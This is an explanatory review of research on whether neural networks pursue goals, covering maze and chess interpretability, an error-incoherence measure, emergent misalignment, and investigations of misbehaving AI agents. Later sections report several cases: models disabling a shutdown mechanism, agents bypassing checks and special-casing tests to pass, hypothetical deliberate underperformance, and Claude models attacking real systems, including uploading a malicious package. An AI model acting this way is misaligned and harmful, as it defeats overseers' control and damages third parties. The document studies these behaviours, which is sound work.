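An earlier study had more success changing a target from inside the network. Mini and colleagues studied the maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through its network track the location of the cheese.

The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. At squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, this changed the agent's preferred move in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. They could also often send the agent to a chosen region by raising one of the 32,768 values in that layer.

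The edits gave only partial control. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels steered the agent slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

These edits change where the cheese appears to be, not what the agent aims for. An agent that steers towards cheese without comparing routes would respond the same way. Mini and colleagues also computed how the presence of cheese changes the network's activity. When they subtracted that difference, the agent went for the cheese much less, often as if it had not seen it. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more. The experiment therefore shows that an internal mark of the target guides the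 agent, but it doesn't show an objective that ranks possible destinations.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Researchers have studied the network without the search. It then produces a move in a single pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead must come from the network.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used puzzles with one winning move. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

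To test this, the researchers slightly altered each position so that the winning move worked less well. They then copied the network's activity for one square from the altered position into the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square with no obvious role in each puzzle would, on average, lower it only to about 37%.

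Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting this one connection was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

The study used only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the results don't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so it didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives.

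Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disrupting the activity for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. This suggests that later moves in both lines affect the choice. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was hard to detect, but could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

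### Correct solutions that later layers override

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted a method for finding which move Leela would choose if it stopped after an earlier layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the top move was the winning one at an earlier layer but not in the final output. In almost half of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

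The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The square of the third move had the same unusual influence as before, and a probe identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned tendency towards safe play. In the late layers, the network increasingly favours moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers calculated a change in the network's activity that would make it put less weight on reducing threats, and applied it near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7% of the overridden solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved.

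The experiments do not establish that the network has a goal of safety that competes with winning, although one could describe it that way. The researchers designed the change to turn the output away from safe moves, so it would work whether the network scores positions for safety or merely has cautious habits. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the effect may be a general push towards aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward.

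Other evidence counts against a rival goal. In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, a separate output of the network gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. The training objective also favoured the right move. Leela is trained to match the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average weight of 93.1%. Caution that usually helps in ordinary games probably carried over to rare positions where it is a mistake.

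Finding a working algorithm inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its output. The network may compute the right answer but still give a wrong one because some other learned tendency prevents it from using the right answer.

### Four internal tests

These cases suggest four tests for whether a network searches by a represented objective:

- **Candidates:** the network represents several possible answers or plans before it settles on one.
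- **Selection:** a score decides which candidate survives, and changing the score changes the choice.
- **Computation:** more computation gives better results.
- **Redirection:** after someone edits the target inside the network, it works out a new way to get there.

The addition circuit provides a useful comparison, because researchers understand it well and it does not search.

| Test | Addition circuit | Sokoban network | Maze network | Leela's network |
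|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Only after it has computed the sum | Rival routes | Not shown | Two lines in some puzzles |
| Selection | The score only identifies the sum | The stronger route wins, but strength is a crude score | Not shown | Not shown |
| Computation | Fixed number of steps | Solves more levels | Fixed number of steps | Fixed number of steps |
| Redirection | No target to edit | Edits to the plan work, edits to the target mostly failed | Partly | Not shown |

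The addition circuit fails the first two tests because it scores the possible answers only after it has computed the sum. The Sokoban network represents competing routes while it is still building its plan, and their relative strength affects which one it completes.

More computation would not help the addition circuit, because nothing is left to improve once it has the angle of the sum. But testing whether more computation helps can mislead on its own. A program that adds column by column does better with more time if it was previously stopped after two columns, though it does no search. And a network with a fixed number of layers might complete a short search within a single pass, so a lack of extra steps doesn't rule out search.

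An edit can also change the addition circuit's answer without redirecting a search. In the example of 2 + 4 modulo 5, moving the circuit's point from 72 to 144 degrees changes the output from 1 to 2, but the edit replaces a finished result. After an edit to its plan, the Sokoban network instead built the rest of a route to fit the change.

Removing the key frequencies ruins addition, and erasing the path channels severely damages play in Sokoban. Both ablations show that the network depends on the removed component, but not whether that component takes part in a search.

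The tests are harder to apply to language models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that these models encode alternatives to the answer they give. This is relevant to the first test but does not show that the models use a score to select among them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that even when a probe detects strong signs of information about future output, that information does not necessarily influence what the model writes.

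A plan that a model writes out is not good evidence that the plan guided its actions. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, playing noughts and crosses on a three-by-three board. The model wrote a plan several moves long to force a win, and its next move was the best one available. In the same text, it miscounted the pieces and described the rows incorrectly, so it is doubtful that the written plan produced the move.

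## Failures of language models: scattered errors, consistent errors and goals

Internal tests are hard to apply to language models, so researchers have also looked for signs of goals in how these models fail. One approach is to give a model the same task many times. If it fails the same way every time, it might be pursuing a wrong goal, whereas confusion seems more likely if its failures vary.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The title comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper. The essay describes humans as intelligent but still "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour, and suggests that very capable AI systems might be one too.

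### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The measurement splits a model's average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if all of the error comes from scatter.

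Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, and the right answer is A. One version of the calculation writes each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). If the model chooses A four times and each of the other options twice, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the squared bias is $0.6^2+3\times 0.2^2=0.48$. Each wrong answer differs from A by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2, and six wrong answers out of ten give an average squared error of 1.2. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.72, so the error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6.

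| Ten answers (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A seven times, B three times | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| A seven times; B, C and D once each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests show which parts work. The models also answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objective. In most tests, the researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they had no fixed target for measuring bias, so they measured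 only how much the answers varied.

The clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models wrote more reasoning or took more actions. Harder questions also tend to take longer, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. For most models, choosing a setting that allows more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number, as theory predicts.

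The comparison does not prove that long reasoning causes scatter. One critic suggested that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

The results on model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right target before learning to pursue it reliably.

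They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Consistent faults and inconsistent goals

Hägele and colleagues equate failures dominated by bias with "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". But the addition network that ignores the thousands digits would also have an error-incoherence of 0, because it gives the same wrong total every time. Low error-incoherence is therefore compatible with having a goal, but it does not show that a network has one.

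A goal can also produce scattered errors. An agent may lack the skill to reach its target reliably and end up somewhere different each time. It may also benefit from being unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a strong opponent is to choose at random, and a commenter pointed out that this kind of play would count as incoherent under the measure. Several actions may also serve the goal equally well. For example, a model might try to appear less capable by deliberately getting three of ten attempts wrong. Any wrong answer will do, and if it gives B, C and D once each, its answers match the last row of the table, with an error-incoherence of 0.8.

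The model in the third row gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong, yet its error-incoherence is 0.7. This version of the calculation counts switching between right and wrong behaviour as scatter, so a model that only ever makes one mistake on a question has an error-incoherence equal to its share of right answers. A system that pursued a wrong goal in exactly the same way in three runs out of ten could therefore look mostly incoherent.

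The blogger RobertM raised related objections in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if a better model cuts the squared bias from 0.5 to 0.02 and the variance from 0.5 to 0.08, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. RobertM added that the small networks in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is little guide to what a highly capable system would try to do.

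In the discussion that followed, the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. But they defended the approach, arguing that developers already work to reduce the total error and that the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. In their view, a deceptive system would appear as bias because it would consistently cause a specific unwanted outcome.

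This reply holds only if the system acts on its goal in nearly every run and the researchers measure the outcome it pursues. RobertM thought a deceptive system could look friendly but incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring it.

They also disagreed about how likely search is to arise. The paper argues that language models are not naturally optimizers, because almost none of the possible systems that change over time optimize a fixed objective. RobertM objected that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and replied that every interesting property takes work to train. The rarity of optimizers among possible systems is therefore weak evidence about what training will produce, especially when developers want models that can complete long tasks.

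The finding about length still holds despite most of these objections, but it concerns ordinary mistakes. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched the intended ones well on their tasks. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how a model would fail if training had rewarded the wrong thing. The researchers expect bias to matter more in that case.

### Telling a wrong map from a wrong goal

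A model that is trying to do a task may still fail because it lacks a skill, so Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of goal-directedness that takes the model's abilities into account. Suppose a model can pick the shorter of two routes 90% of the time when asked directly, but takes it only half the time when running an errand. Lack of ability does not explain most of that shortfall. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

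In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a grid written as text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with varying numbers of walls.

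Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. This is evidence against a simple rule such as always moving right, which would have failed in a reflected grid. However, a general rule of moving towards the goal square would also pass this test without comparing routes.

In another version, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of trials.

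The reinforcement learning agent that collected too many keys had learned their value from rewards in the same game. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B may instead have learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. The model's behaviour alone does not show whether the key is a second goal or a distraction.

The internal evidence helps most with a different ambiguity. If the model moves left when the goal is on the right, it may not be aiming for the goal, or it may be aiming for it but have the wrong position for it. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was poor at finding walls.

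The researchers then checked the model's moves against this reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map, which suggests that many of the errors came from a faulty picture of the grid. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so many moves would be right even on a badly wrong map. But in grids with few walls the share reached 88.4%, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

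Another probe, used to detect plans, predicted the model's next move with 66.5% accuracy after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, but guessing would succeed in about 0.1%.

Beyond what the behaviour shows, these results point to a possible map and a short plan in the model, but not to a score by which it compares routes. The evidence that the model uses the map is weak. When the researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, its moves changed only when they made the replacement in all layers at once. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, edits to the plan often redirected the agent.

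### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) gave language models a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

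As with the three voters, the training examples fit both a narrow pattern, "write insecure code", and a broader one, "behave maliciously". Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models often learn the broader pattern.

One explanation is that the model adopts a persona. It has learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of characters, and fine-tuning makes the villainous ones more active. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates a network's activity into many features. Features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm had become stronger, while those related to safety and to being an assistant had become weaker.

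The researchers also controlled the behaviour through single features. Strengthening one made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behaviour almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

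*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival account, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas apart. The paper proposes a test to distinguish this damage from a shift in the assistant's persona. Researchers could fine-tune a model on harmful examples while training it to preserve its original answers in the role of each persona. If the assistant still became harmful, its persona could have shifted without a general collapse.

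Training may simply strengthen a general feature that makes many kinds of answers more harmful. This explanation is simpler than one that relies on a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier findings that separately trained models end up with nearly the same change in their internal activity, and that different narrow tasks alter overlapping parts of the weights. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), shifting an existing feature lowers the training loss faster than learning the narrow behaviour, which would make the broad change easier for training to find.

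The evidence for a shared, causally important feature is strong, because researchers can increase or decrease the behaviour by adjusting the feature. Calling it a persona is a further interpretation, based on the text it responds to. The security class experiment gives this interpretation some support, since the same code had a different effect when the user had openly asked for it. But a general feature for harmful intent could also explain this difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the effect should be called emergent, or whether the original model already treats the narrow and broad cases as similar.

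The goal explanation makes the stronger claim that the fine-tuned model chooses its actions by how much harm they would do. Such a model should find another way to cause harm when something blocks the first. The evidence described here is mostly about models' written answers to questions, and strengthening a feature changes those answers whether or not the model compares outcomes. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models also describe themselves as more harmful, but this may be part of the persona.

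A persona could still lead a model to pursue a goal in practice. A model that imitates a villain and can plan might plan as the villain would, particularly if it can use tools.

Emergent misalignment also shows why error-incoherence is a weak sign of goals. If a model gives one particular harmful answer to a question in 20% of runs and the right answer otherwise, its error-incoherence is 0.8. If a stronger push on the same feature raises the rate to 62%, error-incoherence falls to 0.38, even though the cause of the errors is the same.

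### Investigating why a model misbehaved

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading too much into apparent scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare current research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers often credited the animals with more than the evidence supported. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects real incidents that are similarly hard to interpret. A coding agent that deletes files may be pursuing its own objective, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions.

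*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realizing it. It lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers later found benign explanations. For example, some models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The models stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems.

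The essay also describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The model had to save a small change to a software library, but a checking program blocked it because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, contrary to its instructions. Its written reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

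To test whether the model was avoiding effort, the researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workarounds became steadily rarer. They also asked the model what someone else should do in the same situation. It never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. They then let it choose how thoroughly a reviewer would check its work, and it did not choose a narrower review more often when it had cheated. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. They warned that it may have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice.

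In this real case, scattered behaviour had a systematic cause. The model followed its instructions in most runs, but its lapses depended predictably on how much work the task required. Repeating one version of the task would have shown only that the lapses were scattered, so it took changing the amount of work to reveal the cause. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, also concludes that cheating on tests is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

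Consistent misbehaviour can be just as ambiguous. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), AI agents wrote programs from a specification that one of the tests contradicted. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes by adding a special case to make that test pass. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 episodes, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Kimi's explanations are more informative than Gemini's consistency, because an agent trying to deceive its users would have little reason to point out the problem.

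Laboratories now investigate their own models in similar ways. Anthropic examined four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, because Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs.

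In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, and when that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

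Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. To test this, investigators restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

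The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A mistaken belief therefore explains more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than of Mythos 5's, although Anthropic still considered Opus 4.7's failure to check reckless.

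Mythos 5's behaviour is much better evidence of a goal than anything the addition networks did, because when one route failed, it found another to the same result. But that result was the aim of the exercise, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in any of the incidents. The failure was in the steps the model took to complete its task. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, is conducting its own investigation.

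Anthropic's system cards fit this picture. The card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described violations in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which again served the user's task and no independent goal. A knowing violation like this can count as misalignment under the definition in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, even though the model is pursuing the user's goal.
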